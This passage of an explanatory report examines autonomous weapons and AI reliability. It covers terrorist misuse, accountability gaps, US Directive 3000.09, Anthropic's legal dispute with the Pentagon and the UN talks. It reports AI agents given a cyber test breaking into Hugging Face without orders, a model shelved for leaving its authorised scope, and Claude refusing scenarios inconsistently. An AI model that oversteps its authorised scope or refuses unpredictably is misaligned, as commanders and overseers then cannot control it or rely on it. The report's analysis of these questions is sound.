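Low accuracy is also a weak restraint on groups that don't care whom they kill. A recogniser that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is useless to an army that obeys the law, but a terrorist who wants to attack a crowd doesn't need to make that distinction. Such a group can also choose tasks that AI does well, such as flying a drone to a fixed address without a radio signal that the police could jam. An army has to operate in whatever conditions it meets during a war, so uneven AI performance is a bigger problem for it.

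Restrictions on the most capable models would do little about this kind of attack, because it requires little AI capability. Controls on explosives and better defences against small drones would address it more directly, however fast AI improves.

### Weapons that are hacked or exceed their orders

An AI system can be skilled without reliably following instructions. In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

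The White House memorandum defines these qualities separately. Reliability is the ability to perform as required under given conditions, and robustness is the ability to keep performing outside the intended conditions. Steerability means people can shape the system's behaviour towards their objectives, and controllability means they can monitor and correct it. So a weapon could, for example, be highly reliable at destroying tanks but hard to call back.

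More capable autonomous weapons can do more harm overall even if they also follow orders more reliably. If a new system exceeds its orders half as often as the old one, but an army gives it control of ten times as many weapons, the expected damage is five times as great. A more capable system may also find ways to reach its goal that its commander never thought to forbid. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had been given a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, although they had not been ordered to attack a company.

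A hacked weapon raises a similar problem, because the attacker can then use all of its capabilities. AI can help attackers find flaws and defenders repair them, so general progress doesn't clearly favour either side, though it does increase what the winner gains.

### Who is responsible when no one made a mistake?

If a soldier deliberately shoots a civilian, a court can try the soldier and any commander who ordered the shooting, or who knew such crimes were likely and did nothing. An autonomous weapon spreads the decision over many people. A programmer wrote part of its software years earlier, an official approved it after tests, and an officer activated it in a place where it had worked before. If the weapon kills a civilian, each of them may still have acted reasonably.

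Better performance makes such deaths rarer, but it does not close this gap, because each death becomes harder to blame on anybody. An officer who uses a weapon that fails one time in five is reckless, but if the weapon has failed only once in 100,000 attacks, the officer has a good defence, and so do the people who built and approved it.

Some would reply that war has always included accidents for which nobody is guilty, such as a shell that lands short because of a faulty fuse. The state that fired it can still owe compensation. Governments could also decide in advance who will answer for an autonomous weapon, much as many countries hold the owner of a dangerous animal liable even if the owner did nothing wrong. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, propose oversight throughout a system's life, limits on its design, and meaningful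 human control. Records of each decision from design to use would at least show who knew about a weakness.

These measures are legal and administrative, so a country could adopt or omit them regardless of how capable its systems are. The White House memorandum makes commanders accountable for protecting American civil liberties when their forces use AI, but it does not settle who would be accountable for a mistaken strike abroad.

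### The objection to a machine deciding to kill

Many people would object even to an autonomous weapon that never made a mistake. They believe that killing a person is justifiable only if another person has weighed that life and decided to end it, and that a machine matching a face or a uniform to a pattern has not done so. On this view, the victim suffers a wrong beyond the death itself, which a lower error rate would not remove.

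Critics of this objection answer that the people killed gain nothing from a human decision. Artillery crews have long fired at places they could not see, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Somebody also decides to activate an autonomous weapon, so the human decision just comes earlier. Defenders of the objection can accept all this and reply that the earlier decision is about a type of target, not the person who dies, and that many states have banned landmines partly for that reason.

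The disagreement is sharpest when avoiding autonomous weapons would lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose that an army could destroy an enemy force with autonomous weapons and kill 10 civilians, or use soldiers and kill 50. Someone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters must choose the autonomous weapons. Someone who thinks that machine killing is wrong in itself may still choose them as the lesser evil, or may hold that no number of lives saved could justify using them. Evidence about AI's skill can change the estimated death tolls, but it can't settle how to weigh them against the moral objection.

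One version of the objection is that machines do not understand what death means. This version depends on AI's abilities, though not on its accuracy, because a future machine that did understand might be acceptable. No advance in AI would answer another version, which holds that no machine may have power over whether people live or die.

### US rules and the competence they assume

As AI improves, more autonomous weapons can meet rules that allow a weapon if it performs well enough, but rules that forbid an act however well a machine performs it still apply.

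US policy mostly follows the first pattern. The main rule, Directive 3000.09, was last rewritten in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through reviews before the armed forces can use them, as Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* notes. The weapons' design must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive also calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt. It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and "appropriate" is flexible enough that officials could decide less human judgment is needed as evidence grows that the weapons work.

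The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered an update by 3 September, and a yearly review after that because AI's capabilities evolve quickly. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggested that the order could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline.

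Other US policies emphasise speed. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy committed it to becoming an "AI-first" force "across all components". On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept, although the Army has orders to speed up its first autonomous artillery and combat vehicles so that units receive them by the 2028 financial year. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for the command two months after Hegseth proposed it.

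Rules that tie a system's autonomy to its competence require people who can measure that competence. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. The auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. A department that intends to allow systems more autonomy as they are shown to be competent would need many more evaluators.

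### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models in autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that the company considers AI models too unreliable to use safely in autonomous weapons, and regards domestic surveillance as a violation of rights. Progress in AI would weaken the first objection but not the second. If a future Claude were demonstrably reliable in combat, Anthropic would have to drop its objection to autonomous weapons or find another reason for it.

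The disagreement escalated during negotiations over a $200 million contract. The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

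Courts have disagreed about the two designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one in March and ruled on 27 August that it was "illegal and baseless". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that this second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department.

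The appeals court's reasoning also depended on reliability. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, whereas Anthropic worried that it would do the wrong thing when a weapon depended on it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers at one agency. The court found the Pentagon's fear reasonable and held that the law did not require hostile intent on Anthropic's part.

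The tests by Li and colleagues give some support to both worries. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the law in 8 per cent of the legal tests and refused 8.1 per cent of the scenarios. Refusals did not track legal danger, since all three commercial models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none refused equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet region. A commander could not easily predict when such a model would refuse.

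The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

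Whatever the courts decide, a company's limits now matter less. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate this policy, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. One proposal, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover fewer of them as the technology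 improved, but the ban on targeting people would apply however well a weapon worked.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that, a month earlier, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on an instrument.

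Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

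The two-year timetable makes the choice between the two kinds of rule more important. AI can improve a great deal in two years, as its progress at hacking showed. If the experts define an unacceptable weapon by the errors that today's systems make, the weapons on sale in 2028 may no longer make those errors and so fall outside the definition. The experts could instead require tests in the conditions of intended use, repeated after every major software update. Those tests would remain meaningful as AI improved. They would not answer the objection to machines that kill people, and states that object on those grounds will probably keep asking for a ban.
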